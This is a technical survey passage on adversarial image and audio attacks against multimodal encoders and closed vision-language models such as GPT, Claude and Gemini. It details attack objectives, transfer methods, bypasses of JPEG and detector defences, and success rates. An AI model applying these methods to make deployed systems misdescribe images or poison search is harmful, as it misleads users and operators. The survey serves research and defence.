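An example in *Adversarial Attacks to Multi-Modal Models* (Dou, Hu and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a picture and its caption can have a low similarity because they are in different modalities, rather than because they share little content. In ImageBind, a photograph of a tiger has a similarity of 0.67 to a generated picture of a tiger, but only 0.29 to the text "A huge tiger".

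An encoder can still match images with texts despite the gap between their embeddings. Suppose each embedding has three numbers, where the first depends only on the modality and the other two describe the content. A tiger photo is (3, 4, 0), a dog photo is (3, 0, 4), and the words "tiger" and "dog" are (−3, 4, 0) and (−3, 0, 4). The tiger photo has a cosine of 0.28 with "tiger" and −0.36 with "dog", so a text classifier labels it correctly. Its cosine with the dog photo is higher, at 0.36, but this doesn't affect the label because the classifier compares the photo only with text embeddings.

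Because of the gap, an attack can bring an altered input closer to a text than a real example would be. If an attack could move the dog photo's embedding to (−3, 4, 0), the photo would score 1 against "tiger", while a real tiger photo scores 0.28. In every row of the table, the altered inputs are closer to their unrelated texts than genuine inputs are to their matching texts.

### Results with the encoder's weights

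Zhang, Jha and colleagues altered 100 inputs from each dataset, giving each a random target and running PGD for 7,500 steps. With a perturbation budget of only 1/255, ImageBind assigned the target label to 93% of the altered images and AudioCLIP to 90%. At 4/255, both reached 100%. By comparison, ImageBind classified 67% of unaltered images correctly, and AudioCLIP 27%.

These classification results are less surprising than they look, because the attacker aimed at the same sentence the classifier used for the target class, which made the test effectively white-box.

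Sounds needed larger changes on ImageBind. The attack produced the target label for 13% of recordings at a budget of 0.005, 67% at 0.01 and 100% at 0.05. On AudioCLIP it reached 93% at 0.005, but AudioCLIP takes the raw waveform, so the same budget allows a different change. Heat images were the hardest to attack. With two possible labels, "Person" and "Street", ImageBind misclassified 32% of them without an attack, 39% at a budget of 1/255 and 100% at 8/255. The researchers suggest that heat images are harder to attack because they have one colour channel instead of three, which leaves the attacker fewer values to change.

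The generation tests are better evidence that the error spreads, because the attacker did not use the generator. BindDiffusion, which generates pictures from ImageBind embeddings, received images altered with a budget of 16/255. A separate classifier ranked the target label first for 64% of the generated pictures and among the top five for 92%. It ranked the original label first for only 42% of the pictures generated from unaltered images, so the generator often failed even without an attack.

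Another test used PandaGPT, a language model that answers questions about ImageBind embeddings. The researchers steered heat images toward the text "A criminal with a gun" and asked PandaGPT what they showed. PandaGPT handled heat embeddings badly, so the researchers passed the heat images through the encoder for ordinary images. GPT-4o judged that about two thirds of the answers described something unsafe (the paper gives both 64% and 68%), compared with none for the original images.

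### Results without the weights

The transfer attacks used two versions of OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, as surrogates. Illusions built on its vision transformer fooled ImageBind on 100% of images and AudioCLIP on 1%. Those built on its convolutional ResNet-50 fooled AudioCLIP on 88% and ImageBind on none. Illusions built on both surrogates together fooled ImageBind on 100% and AudioCLIP on 90%.

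These results show transfer between related encoders more than transfer to unknown ones. ImageBind's image encoder comes from a CLIP transformer, and AudioCLIP started from a CLIP ResNet-50. The AudioCLIP results also come from a partly trained version that was still close to CLIP, and the illusions did not transfer to the finished model.

An attacker without a surrogate model can query the encoder for embeddings. Zhang, Jha and colleagues adapted the Square attack to do this. Their version makes random changes to an image and keeps those that move its embedding closer to the target and, if the attacker knows other labels, farther from the embeddings of those labels. With perturbations of up to 16/255, it succeeded on 98% of images against ImageBind after an average of 18,942 queries, and on 100% against AudioCLIP after an average of 4,112.

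These attacks stopped as soon as they fooled the classifier. On ImageBind, the average similarity to the target at that point was 0.26, slightly below that of a genuine pair, and none of the images led BindDiffusion to draw the target. When the attacks ran for the full 100,000 queries, the similarity was 0.37 and 38% of the drawings showed the target. An image fools a classifier if the target is the nearest label, but fooling a generator apparently requires an embedding much closer to the target. Tasks that use the same embedding space share the vulnerability, but a particular altered image may work against one and not another.

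The researchers also attacked Titan, a commercial embedding model from Amazon whose design is secret. The query attack fooled a text classifier built on Titan for 30% of 50 images. Starting from illusions made on the surrogates raised this to 42%, although only 3% of those illusions worked without further queries. The attacks cost a little over a dollar per image at the prices of the time. The altered images reached a similarity of 0.42 on Titan, below the 0.47 of matched pairs. The claim that illusions lie closer than real matches therefore holds only for an attacker with access to gradients or many queries.

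### The countermeasures tested

Compressing images with JPEG before encoding them lowered the attack's success rate from 100% to 5% on ImageBind and 27% on AudioCLIP. Zhang, Jha and colleagues then included an approximation of JPEG in the optimisation, so that the gradients accounted for the compression. After compression, the new illusions succeeded 88% of the time on ImageBind and 94% on AudioCLIP.

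They also tested a detector that compares an image's embedding with those of slightly altered copies, such as blurred, flipped or recoloured versions. On ImageBind, the average similarity was 0.88 for ordinary images and 0.37 for illusions, a difference a defender could easily use. For the JPEG-resistant illusions it was 0.78, which overlaps with the values for ordinary images. Making an attack survive one transformation seems to make it more stable under others too.

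The researchers argue against two further defences without testing them. The first is a guarantee that no change to the pixels below some limit can move the embedding far. They show one change above 0.3 (on a scale from 0 to 1) that leaves a picture looking the same and another below 0.3 that changes its meaning, so no single limit handles both cases correctly. The second is adversarial training, which they expect to make the embeddings much less accurate.

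### A text, a picture or several targets

An attacker who starts with text can avoid crossing the gap between modalities by first generating or finding an image that matches the text, then using it in a guide-image attack. CrossFire, by Dou and colleagues, generates the image with Stable Diffusion, scales the embeddings of the source and the generated image to length 1, and uses PGD to reduce the distance between them. For audio, it uses a text-to-audio program instead. One variant of AttackVLM, by Zhao and colleagues (2023), generates an image from the target text or finds one in a public dataset, then raises the cosine similarity between that image's embedding and the attacked image's.

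A third option is to use many related texts. The Proxy Targeted Attack of Zhang, Zhang and colleagues minimises

$$1-\frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{j=1}^{N_c}\cos\big(f(x+\delta),g(t_j)\big)+\frac{\alpha}{N_s}\sum_{i=1}^{N_s}\lVert f(x+\delta)-f(x_i)\rVert_2 ,$$

where the $t_j$ are texts about the target and the $x_i$ are ordinary images of it. The first part brings the embedding closer to all the texts. The second keeps it near real images, which helps it avoid detectors that look for unusual embeddings, and α sets the balance between the two.

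The next table compares the choices at a budget of 8/255. The drawing results come from Dou and colleagues, who used ImageNet photographs and the text "A huge tiger". The other results, from Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, are averages over two datasets and three encoders. They tested the altered images on texts the attacker had not used. The percentages in brackets count only altered images that escaped an anomaly detector.

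| Target | Drawing the target | Classification | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text itself | 49% | 93.2% (20.0%) | 46.5% (14.8%) |
| Generated image, CrossFire | 93% | 35.1% (31.0%) | 0% (0%) |
| Generated image, AttackVLM variant | not tested | 37.3% (28.7%) | 0% (0%) |
| Several related texts | not tested | 98.3% (84.2%) | 77.7% (61.8%) |

Several related texts are the best target for matching images with texts, and a generated image is the worst. A generated image works much better than the text for drawing pictures, however. The gap between image and text embeddings explains both results. In retrieval, the altered image has to be more similar to the query than every real image is. In the small example, a perfect imitation of a tiger picture scores 0.28 against "tiger", no higher than the real tiger photos, while an image whose embedding has moved across the gap to the text side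 can score higher than all of them.

A generator has to interpret the embedding it receives rather than rank competing images, and it probably does this best in the region where image embeddings normally lie. PandaGPT's training supports this explanation. Its developers fine-tuned it only on images paired with text, and it sometimes describes the embedding of a sound as if it were a picture.

The drawing test was narrow, however, with one target text and a classifier that chose among ten labels, all of them animals. Zhang, Jha and colleagues reported 64% for BindDiffusion at twice the budget, so a text target can work for generation too. CrossFire also did worse with a text that combined two things. For "A dog is playing ball" at 16/255, 56% of the drawings and 14% of the descriptions included both the dog and the ball, compared with 26% and 4% for the text target.

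Dou and colleagues also tested CrossFire in a black-box setting, where the attacker used ImageBind and the victim used OpenCLIP. Its success rate in drawing the tiger fell only from 98% to 92% at 16/255. This is another case of transfer between related models, since illusions built on ImageBind also fooled the OpenCLIP transformer on every image.

Simple image processing weakened CrossFire far less than it weakened the illusions. At the same budget, JPEG compression reduced its success rate with drawings to 91%, and random rotation reduced it only to 97%. A picture target may lead to a less fragile perturbation, but the test with ten labels was also easier than classification against ImageNet's labels. The paper reports no results for the text target after the same processing, so the cause is unclear.

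### Paraphrases and detection

An embedding that matches one sentence may not match other ways of saying the same thing. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues steered an image toward "A photo of an elephant". The image ranked first in a search for those exact words but far lower for "A walking elephant". This is a serious weakness of attacks with a single text target, because an attacker rarely knows exactly what a user will type or which sentences a classifier's owner has chosen.

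An image altered to match one text may not match a paraphrase of that text. Suppose the altered image is 20° from its target text, a cosine of 0.94, and the paraphrase is 60° from the target. The image is then between 40° and 80° from the paraphrase, with a cosine between 0.77 and 0.17. A genuine image-text pair in ImageBind has a cosine of about 0.29, so the altered image could match the paraphrase much better than a genuine image does, or worse. Because real images and texts are so far apart, the attack can work for some paraphrases, but not for all of them.

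The objection matters little for classification. Single-text illusions were still assigned the intended class for 77% to 100% of images when the classifier used different sentences, because other phrasings of "elephant" usually remain closer than the names of other classes. The objection matters much more in retrieval, especially with full captions. In a test on MS-COCO's captioned photographs, the attacker knew only keywords such as "boat" and "person", and illusions ranked first for 20% of the related captions on ImageBind, 29% on LanguageBind (a similar model organised around text) and 10% on One-PEACE, which processes images, text and sound in one network.

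With 50 captions as targets, these rates rose to 71%, 87% and 31%. Retrieval success for altered sounds on another dataset improved even more, from 0.3% to 65%. The researchers found that a few dozen target texts are enough. Paraphrases therefore defeat many attacks aimed at one sentence, but an attacker who knows the topic can overcome much of this problem by targeting several texts about it.

Their theoretical argument for this is weaker than their measurements. They prove that if the embedding of the user's text lies inside the convex hull of the attacker's text embeddings, the altered image is at least as similar to the user's text as it is to the attacker's worst-matched text. But in a space with hundreds of dimensions, a new sentence will almost never lie inside the convex hull of 50 others.

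The gap also makes illusions conspicuous. An image that has crossed to the text side is unlike any ordinary image, and common outlier detectors ranked the single-text illusions among the most suspicious 1% or so of images. A second theorem describes the attacker's compromise. The lowest possible average squared distance to the target texts is

$$\big(\max\{\lVert\Delta\rVert_2-\sqrt{\beta-\sigma_S},\,0\}\big)^2+\sigma_T ,$$

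where $\Delta$ is the modality gap, $\beta$ is the limit the detector sets on the average squared distance to real images, and $\sigma_S$ and $\sigma_T$ measure how widely the images and texts spread. In the small example, the average tiger photo and the average tiger text are 6 apart. If the detector lets the altered image stray 2 from the average photo, it remains 4 from the average text, which gives 16 plus the spread of the texts. This is the best embedding in principle; the theorem does not show that any small change to the pixels can produce it.

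The compromise still favours the attacker, as the bracketed results in the table show. But the two figures for several texts come from different altered images, because the researchers set α to zero and used only texts when there was no detector, and added the pull toward real images when there was one. The retrieval images also remained fairly suspicious, ranking on average in the top 3% to 9%.

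### Pushing matched pairs apart

An attacker who only wants to cause errors can push an image away from the texts that describe it. Zheng, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Understanding of Adversarial Vulnerability Regarding Unimodal Models and Vision-Language Pre-training Models*, do this with the Feature Guidance Attack. Given a list of texts $t_j$, of which the $n$ texts in the set $Y$ match the image, it maximises

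$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in Y}\ln\frac{e^{f(x+\delta)\cdot g(t_i)}}{\sum_j e^{f(x+\delta)\cdot g(t_j)}} .$$

Suppose a dog photo has dot products of 2 with "dog", 1.5 with "wolf" and 0 with "bus". The gradient pushes the embedding away from "dog" with a weight of 0.43, toward "wolf" with 0.35 and toward "bus" with 0.08. The attack therefore tends to move the embedding toward the nearest wrong text, without the attacker specifying a target. In a test on CIFAR-10, CLIP usually gave the altered image its second-choice label for the original. An illusion, by contrast, has to move the embedding to whatever text the attacker picked, however far away it is.

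Zheng and colleagues compared this with moving away from the image's original embedding. The results below are for CLIP, with the paper's usual budget of 2/255 and ten steps. The last column gives the share of images in Flickr30k, a set of captioned photographs, for which a correct caption ranked first.

| What the attack moves away from | ImageNet accuracy | Correct caption first |
|---|---|---|
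| No attack | 62.3% | 81.5% |
| The original embedding | 15.3% | 25.6% |
| Matching names among 80 object names | not tested | 16.6% |
| Matching names among 1,000 ImageNet classes | 0.004% | 11.5% |
| The matching captions | not tested | 0.0% |

Like class centroids, the texts give the attack a useful direction. On ImageNet the attack is hardly new, since moving away from the correct class sentence is the ordinary label attack on a text classifier. The caption results with object names are more interesting because the attacker did not know the captions or which objects were in the picture. The attacker used the five names closest to the image from a generic list, and this did more damage than the loss without text.

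Transfer was still weak between dissimilar models. The strongest version, which also changes one word of the caption and uses momentum and resizing, succeeded against TCL in 52% of searches for a caption when it was built on the closely related ALBEF. It succeeded against ALBEF in only 14% when it was built on CLIP's transformer.

Targeted images can do far more harm to a search engine than untargeted ones. An untargeted image mostly stops matching its own caption, while an image close to many captions appears in searches for other pictures. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues added altered images to a collection and measured how often a caption still retrieved its own picture first. Four untargeted attacks lowered this rate by at most 4.2 percentage points when altered images made up 10% of the collection. An attack that targeted several related texts, with altered images making up only 1% of the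 collection, lowered the rate from 41.0% to 20.0% on ImageBind and from 39.6% to 12.3% on LanguageBind, but by less than 5 points on One-PEACE.

*CoGA* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) applies the untargeted approach to systems where the attacker knows only the input encoders, not how the system combines image and text or produces its answer. Many current systems fit this description, such as LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, which attach their own language components to a frozen CLIP image encoder.

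CoGA alters both the image and the text. It pushes the image's embedding away from its original position and from the text's embedding. It also generates versions of the text with some words replaced, using the image embedding to choose which words to replace and which version to keep. In one example, changing "walking" to "wandering" and slightly altering the picture made the victim model classify the sentence as contradicting the image. In another, altering the image alone, the question alone, or both independently didn't change a model's correct count of two giraffes, but the coordinated attack changed it to one.

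Wu and colleagues report that the attack works on ALBEF, TCL, CLIP and BLIP, in tasks including retrieval and answering questions about pictures. But it requires control over the text as well as the image, and in many settings the user writes the text. That is one reason Zheng and colleagues concentrate on images. This requirement also limits one of CoGA's own scenarios, in which a victim receives a malicious picture by email and gives it to a model, because the victim will probably write the question.

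## Transfer to closed vision-language models

An attacker can compute gradients on the public CLIP encoder in LLaVA or MiniGPT-4, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of GPT, Claude and Gemini secret. To attack these closed models without querying them, the attacker builds the perturbation on public encoders and relies on it transferring to the closed model. Most studies test targeted attacks. The attacker chooses a source picture, such as a photo of a dog, and a target picture, such as a photo of a fire hydrant, then alters the dog photo so that the closed model describes a hydrant.

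Early attacks such as AttackVLM brought the embedding of the whole source picture close to that of the whole target picture. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Yuan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tested AttackVLM and three other early methods on six closed models, and none succeeded on more than 1% of pictures. The paper's own attack succeeded on 44.5% to 76.8% with the same perturbation budget of 16/255. Attacks developed between the early methods and this one changed which parts of the two pictures have to match.

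### Random crops

*A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) examined why the early attacks failed. Their perturbations were spread almost evenly over the image and contained little recognisable detail. Answers with vague words such as "blurry" or "abstract" made up 6% to 21% of failures on GPT-4o, 11% to 29% on Claude 3.5 and 45% to 76% on Gemini 2.0, depending on the attack. In these cases, the models apparently detected something odd but could not interpret it.

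Their method, M-Attack, cuts a random crop from the altered picture at every step, covering at least half of it, and enlarges the crop to full size. It then maximises

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\cos\big(f_j(C(x+\delta)),\; f_j(x_t)\big),$$

where $C$ is the crop, $x_t$ the target picture and $f_j$ one of $m = 3$ CLIP encoders. The encoders divide the picture into patches of 14, 16 and 32 pixels. Li and colleagues found that smaller patches add finer detail to the perturbation, while larger ones preserve its overall structure.

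Each crop has to resemble the target by itself, so the attack cannot depend on a pattern that works only when the encoder sees the whole picture. Matching whole pictures gave the highest similarity on the surrogates but the lowest success on the victims, so closeness to the target in a surrogate's embedding space is a poor guide to transfer. The attack worked well only when the source picture was cropped, though the target could stay whole. Cropping also acts as random resizing, which helped transfer in earlier attacks on ordinary classifiers.

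Li and colleagues report that their method, M-Attack, succeeded more than 90% of the time on GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. Yuan and colleagues tested it on newer closed models, where it succeeded only 23% to 49% of the time.

### Matching local features

M-Attack still reduces each crop to a single vector, which loses much of the information about individual parts. FOA-Attack, from *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment* (2025), also uses the patch tokens. It groups similar tokens into clusters in both pictures, then matches the cluster centres by optimal transport, which pairs all members of two sets with the smallest total distance.

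Suppose the altered picture has clusters A and B, and the target has one cluster for the hydrant and one for the grass. The cosine distance from A is 0.2 to the hydrant and 0.9 to the grass, and from B it is 0.3 and 0.8. If A and B were each matched to the nearest target cluster, both would be matched to the hydrant and the attack would ignore the grass. Optimal transport has to use all four clusters. Pairing A with the hydrant and B with the grass gives an average distance of 0.5, while the reverse gives 0.6, so optimal transport uses the first pairing. The attack then changes the pixels to lower that average distance.

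On five closed models, FOA-Attack beat M-Attack by 6.5 to 12.6 percentage points under a lenient criterion. Yuan and colleagues later compared the two methods on six newer closed models, using the same three CLIP surrogates for both and a stricter criterion, and FOA-Attack led by 2.1 to 7.1 points.

Using every cluster can also be a weakness. If nothing in the altered picture resembles the grass, forcing a match may push the pixels in a direction that helps only on the surrogate. A successor, IAU-FOA, relaxes the matching requirement for clusters without a good match. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, also vary the picture's brightness and colour balance during optimisation, so that the perturbation depends less on how one encoder responds to them.

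### Directions that encoders share

VCP-Attack (CVPR 2026) is based on the idea that only some directions in a surrogate's embedding space carry over to other encoders. It uses principal component analysis to find the ten directions in which the embeddings vary most and compares pictures only along those. Instead of using one target picture, it moves the altered picture closer in embedding space to a set of reference pictures with the target meaning and further from a set with other meanings.

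There is direct evidence that surrogate models share embedding directions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the ten leading directions of two surrogates overlapped by 0.60 on average, compared with 0.12 for the ten weakest and 0.01 for ten random directions. But one encoder's leading directions accounted for only 17% of the variation in another's embeddings.

On the same pictures, VCP-Attack succeeded 75.3% of the time across GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, compared with 55.8% for M-Attack and 53.5% for FOA-Attack. The new objective may not explain the whole gain, because VCP-Attack used eight CLIP-type surrogates while the other two attacks kept their published settings. On seven open models, VCP-Attack's average success rate was 94.2%. It fell to 87.6% with four surrogates, still well above M-Attack's 71.9%, and to 86.2% without the repelling pictures, but only to 90.9% when a learned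 compression replaced the principal directions. Much of the advantage may therefore come from having many reference pictures and surrogates.

### How FRA-Attack uses frequencies

Yuan and colleagues argue that matching crops or clusters adds less local information than it seems to. Neighbouring patch tokens are strongly correlated, and averaging them into a crop's embedding or a cluster centre mostly repeats what the whole-picture embedding already contains. Their method, FRA-Attack, separates what the tokens share from how they differ.

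It does this with the discrete cosine transform, which expresses a sequence as a sum of waves. For the tokens $e_0, \dots, e_{P-1}$, the component at frequency $k$ is

$$F_k=\sum_{n=0}^{P-1} e_n\cos\!\Big[\frac{\pi}{P}\big(n+\tfrac12\big)k\Big].$$

If four tokens of one number each are (5, 5, 5, 5), then $F_0$ is 20 and the other components are zero. Changing the third token to 9 raises $F_0$ to 24 and makes the others about −1.5, −2.8 and 3.7. The patch that stands out changes the highest-frequency component more than any other except $F_0$, the total. FRA-Attack keeps the strongest of the higher-frequency components in each picture and matches them by optimal transport. It also uses the usual cosine similarity of the whole-picture embeddings.

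These components carry fine detail, as Yuan and colleagues say, but they also carry some coarse structure. The transform reads the tokens row by row, so a difference between the left and right halves of a picture repeats in every row and also counts as high frequency. The components may help because they leave out what all the patches share, whether or not what remains is fine detail.

The second part of the method filters the gradient. Earlier work suggested that the part peculiar to one surrogate lies mostly in rapid changes from pixel to pixel. FRA-Attack therefore transforms the gradient $g$ in two dimensions, weakens the high frequencies and transforms it back:

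$$\tilde g=\mathrm{DCT}^{-1}\big((1-d)^p\;\mathrm{DCT}(g)\big).$$

Here $d$ runs from 0 for a uniform change to 1 for the finest pattern, and $p$ sets the strength of the filter. With $p = 1$, a component at $d = 0.5$ keeps half its size. The first part of the method selects high frequencies across the tokens of an embedding, while the filter removes them across the pixels of a gradient, so the two steps do not conflict. Average success on a panel of six models was 62.8% without a filter, 69.0% at the best filter strength and 53.5% at the highest.

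The main test used 1,000 pairs of source and target pictures, three CLIP surrogates of the same types as M-Attack's, and a budget of 16/255. The 15 models attacked were the 12 below and "thinking" versions of three of them, which reason at length before answering. M-Attack-V2 is a 2026 revision by M-Attack's developers that focuses on finer details of the target picture.

| Victim | M-Attack | FOA-Attack | M-Attack-V2 | FRA-Attack |
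|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 24.0% | 30.9% | 41.2% | 46.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 23.4% | 27.3% | 37.9% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.2% | 51.3% | 64.5% | 76.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.1% | 49.2% | 62.9% | 72.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 26.8% | 30.9% | 47.5% | 50.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42.9% | 47.5% | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (open) | 59.6% | 66.3% | 77.0% | 80.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B (open) | 52.6% | 58.2% | 69.6% | 77.6% |
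| GLM-4.6V (open) | 62.2% | 67.7% | 77.9% | 87.1% |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision (open) | 36.8% | 41.7% | 52.3% | 57.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 (open) | 39.4% | 43.6% | 56.3% | 69.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B (open) | 18.9% | 22.1% | 30.2% | 28.0% |

FRA-Attack clearly beats M-Attack-V2 on the two Claude models, by 12.3 and 10.0 points. On Gemini 2.5 Flash it leads by only 1.5 points, less than the two or three points by which repeated runs varied. Yuan and colleagues also turned off M-Attack-V2's search for extra pictures similar to the target. This makes the comparison a fairer test of the objectives, but it may understate how well the full M-Attack-V2 performs.

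Reasoning did little to protect models against FRA-Attack, probably because they reason about embeddings that are already wrong. The attack's success rate was 46.1% on the thinking version of GPT-5.4, 74.0% on that of Claude Opus 4.6 and 51.0% on that of Gemini 3 Flash, each within three percentage points of the rate on the ordinary version.

### Where FRA-Attack fails

The attack depends heavily on having several surrogates. With a single CLIP encoder, it succeeded on 6% of pictures against GPT-5.4, 23% against Claude Opus 4.6 and 14% against Gemini 3 Flash. M-Attack-V2 did slightly better against GPT-5.4, at 7%.

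Transfer also needs a large perturbation budget. The average success rate across the same three models was 60.0% at 16/255, 28.3% at 8/255 and 4.0% at 4/255. White-box attacks on an encoder often succeed almost every time with budgets this small, so attackers without access to the target model's encoder are still at a serious disadvantage.

A light blur reduced the attack's success rate to 29% on Claude Opus 4.6, 22% on Gemini 3 Flash and 3% on GPT-5.4. This is surprising because the gradient filter should produce a perturbation with broad patterns, which a light blur barely affects. Much of the attack's effect evidently still comes from fine detail. On Gemini 3 Flash, the attack succeeded slightly more often without the filter (53.1%) than with it (50.8%).

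Gemma 3 27B was the only model on which M-Attack-V2 did best in the main comparison. It was also the only one on which the four early attacks had much success, scoring 9% to 16% when they almost never succeeded on other models. Perhaps Gemma sometimes gave similar descriptions of quite different pictures, which this test would count as successes. A success rate for unaltered source pictures would help show whether this happened, but the results don't include one.

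Yuan and colleagues do not expect the method to work well on line drawings or screenshots full of text. They tested it only on descriptions of pictures, not on answers to specific questions.

### Attacks on the encoder and on the whole model

An attacker can also use a complete open vision-language model as the surrogate and compute the loss on its written answer. This end-to-end attack accounts for how the language model uses the embedding, but it takes longer and may fit the perturbation to that model.

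*Grounding-Driven Attack* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) compared untargeted end-to-end and encoder attacks with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The end-to-end attack used BLIP-2 as the surrogate, and the encoder attacks used CLIP ViT-L/14. Attack-Bard moves the image embedding away from the original, while VT-Attack also disrupts individual patch tokens and the relations between them.

| Victim | Its encoder | End-to-end | Attack-Bard | VT-Attack | Grounding-Driven Attack |
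|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 59.4% | 97.8% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| LLaVA | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 28.4% | 38.4% | 46.0% | 55.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | its own | 26.8% | 25.0% | 31.4% | 39.0% |
| InternVL3 | InternViT | 23.0% | 24.2% | 31.6% | 41.2% |
| Kimi-VL | MoonViT | 23.2% | 23.0% | 28.2% | 33.2% |
| BLIP-2 | EVA-CLIP | 84.4% | 26.0% | 27.6% | 38.6% |

The end-to-end attack is by far the best on BLIP-2, where it is a white-box attack. The encoder attacks are best on the two models that share the surrogate's encoder. On the three models that match neither surrogate, the end-to-end attack and Attack-Bard are about equal. Much of the encoder attacks' apparent advantage therefore comes from testing them on models that contain the attacked encoder. They are also faster, though, taking 6 to 10 seconds per picture instead of 28.

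Changing the surrogate while keeping LLaVA as the victim gives the same result. The Grounding-Driven Attack's success rate fell from 55.4% with LLaVA's own type of encoder to 36.6% with a smaller CLIP encoder, 34.2% with SigLIP (another encoder trained on images and text) and 19.6% with DINOv2. OpenFlamingo and LLaVA share an encoder but are not equally vulnerable. The attack success rate of nearly 100% on OpenFlamingo is less impressive than it looks, because OpenFlamingo is a weak model that misclassified 54% of unaltered pictures in a separate test.

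The Grounding-Driven Attack builds on the finding that different encoders focus on different parts of the same picture. It uses a caption to locate the parts it describes, which several models are likely to rely on. It then moves the picture's embedding away from those of the caption and the original picture, and disrupts the patch tokens that correspond to each noun phrase.

It also changes the described parts of the image more than the rest. The limit of 8/255 is an average, so pixels in those parts can change by more than 8 levels, while the rival attacks have to keep every pixel within the limit. When Zhang and colleagues applied an equal limit everywhere, the rate fell to 48.8% on LLaVA, 31.2% on Qwen2.5-VL and 35.4% on InternVL3. These rates are at most four points above VT-Attack's, and the Qwen2.5-VL rate is slightly below it. Most of the method's advantage on these models comes from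 the uneven limit.

With one surrogate model, the attack succeeded on only 16.6% of pictures on GPT-4o and 12.4% on Gemini 2.0 Flash. Using three CLIP encoders as surrogates and randomly changing the input raised these rates to 80.0% and 66.8%, and the same combination reached 81.7% on GPT-5.4. With the same encoders and random changes, VT-Attack reached 64.3% on GPT-4o, 58.5% on Gemini 2.0 Flash and 63.7% on GPT-5.4. On closed models, adding surrogates and varying the input mattered more than the choice between the two attacks' objectives.

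### What counts as success

A description, unlike a classifier's label, can be partly right, so whether an attack succeeded can depend on the test. For example, if the source image is a zebra and the target is a cockatoo, the victim model might describe a black-and-white bird with a hooked beak.

Yuan and colleagues ask the victim to describe the altered picture and the target. GPT-4o then rates the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.5 counts as success. Li and colleagues introduced another measure, the keyword matching rate, which checks whether words for the target's main contents appear in the victim's answer. In Yuan and colleagues' version, GPT-4o selects up to three nouns from the target's description as keywords. They call this free of judgement, although GPT-4o still chooses the words. The table shows FRA-Attack's success by each measure.

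| Criterion | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity above 0.3 | 75.4% | 94.2% | 84.4% |
| Similarity above 0.5 | 44.5% | 76.8% | 50.8% |
| Similarity above 0.7 | 26.8% | 58.5% | 32.5% |
| Similarity above 0.9 | 3.8% | 12.1% | 4.0% |
| At least one keyword | 73% | 92% | 83% |
| Most keywords | 52% | 76% | 64% |
| All keywords | 20% | 28% | 21% |

An attack on GPT-5.4 can therefore have a success rate of 4% or 75%, depending on the threshold. The judge's instructions describe scores from 0.3 to 0.5 as related but not highly similar, so the lowest threshold, which FOA-Attack's results on the five closed models use, accepts many descriptions that miss the target's subject. A threshold of 0.5 is a much better fit for the usual claim that the model describes the target.

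The criterion can also change which attack performs best. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, M-Attack-V2 beats FRA-Attack by 48.6% to 45.5% at a threshold of 0.7. It also leads on GPT-5.4 when most keywords must match. Yuan and colleagues nevertheless state that the methods rank in the same order at every threshold.

The tests of VCP-Attack used a forced choice, in which a language model decided whether the victim's description was closer in meaning to the source or the target. The attack succeeded only if the language model chose the target twice, once with the options in each order. The bird in the example would count as a cockatoo, since the only alternative is a zebra. The same description could fail a keyword test that requires the word "cockatoo", and its similarity score could be above or below 0.5.

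M-Attack averaged 55.8% by forced choice on GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Averaging Yuan and colleagues' M-Attack results for GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash gives 31.0% at a threshold of 0.5 and 65.3% at 0.3. FOA-Attack is slightly behind M-Attack by forced choice but ahead at both thresholds. The two evaluations used different pictures and different versions of Claude Sonnet, so the criterion may not be the only cause of these differences, but the ranking of the two attacks is less certain than it appears from either set of results alone.

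For untargeted attacks, Zhang and colleagues show a judge model the original picture and ask whether the victim's description could reasonably fit it. On 100 examples, pairs of the four judges agreed 84% to 98% of the time, and all four agreed on 82 examples. The results therefore do not depend much on the choice of judge, but the judges might share the same mistakes, and the researchers did not check them against people on these examples.

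In a case study, Zhang and colleagues altered 100 chest X-rays and report that GPT-4.1 chose the wrong diagnosis from four options for 61% of them. Each diagnosis was equally common, so random guessing would be wrong 75% of the time. The case study does not establish how much the attack increased errors, because it gives no error rate for the original X-rays.

### The closed models tested

The results cover several generations of closed models. The dates below are those of the papers.

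| Attack | Date | Closed models tested |
|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | March 2025 | GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Grounding-Driven Attack | February 2026 | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| VCP-Attack | 2026 | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash |
| FRA-Attack | May 2026 | GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash |

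FOA-Attack's own tests date from May 2025. The newest attack, IAU-FOA, dates from October 2026, and Jia and colleagues report that it consistently outperforms earlier transfer attacks on open and closed models. The table includes no tests of the newer models GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which they describe as widely deployed.

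## Defences that protect the embedding

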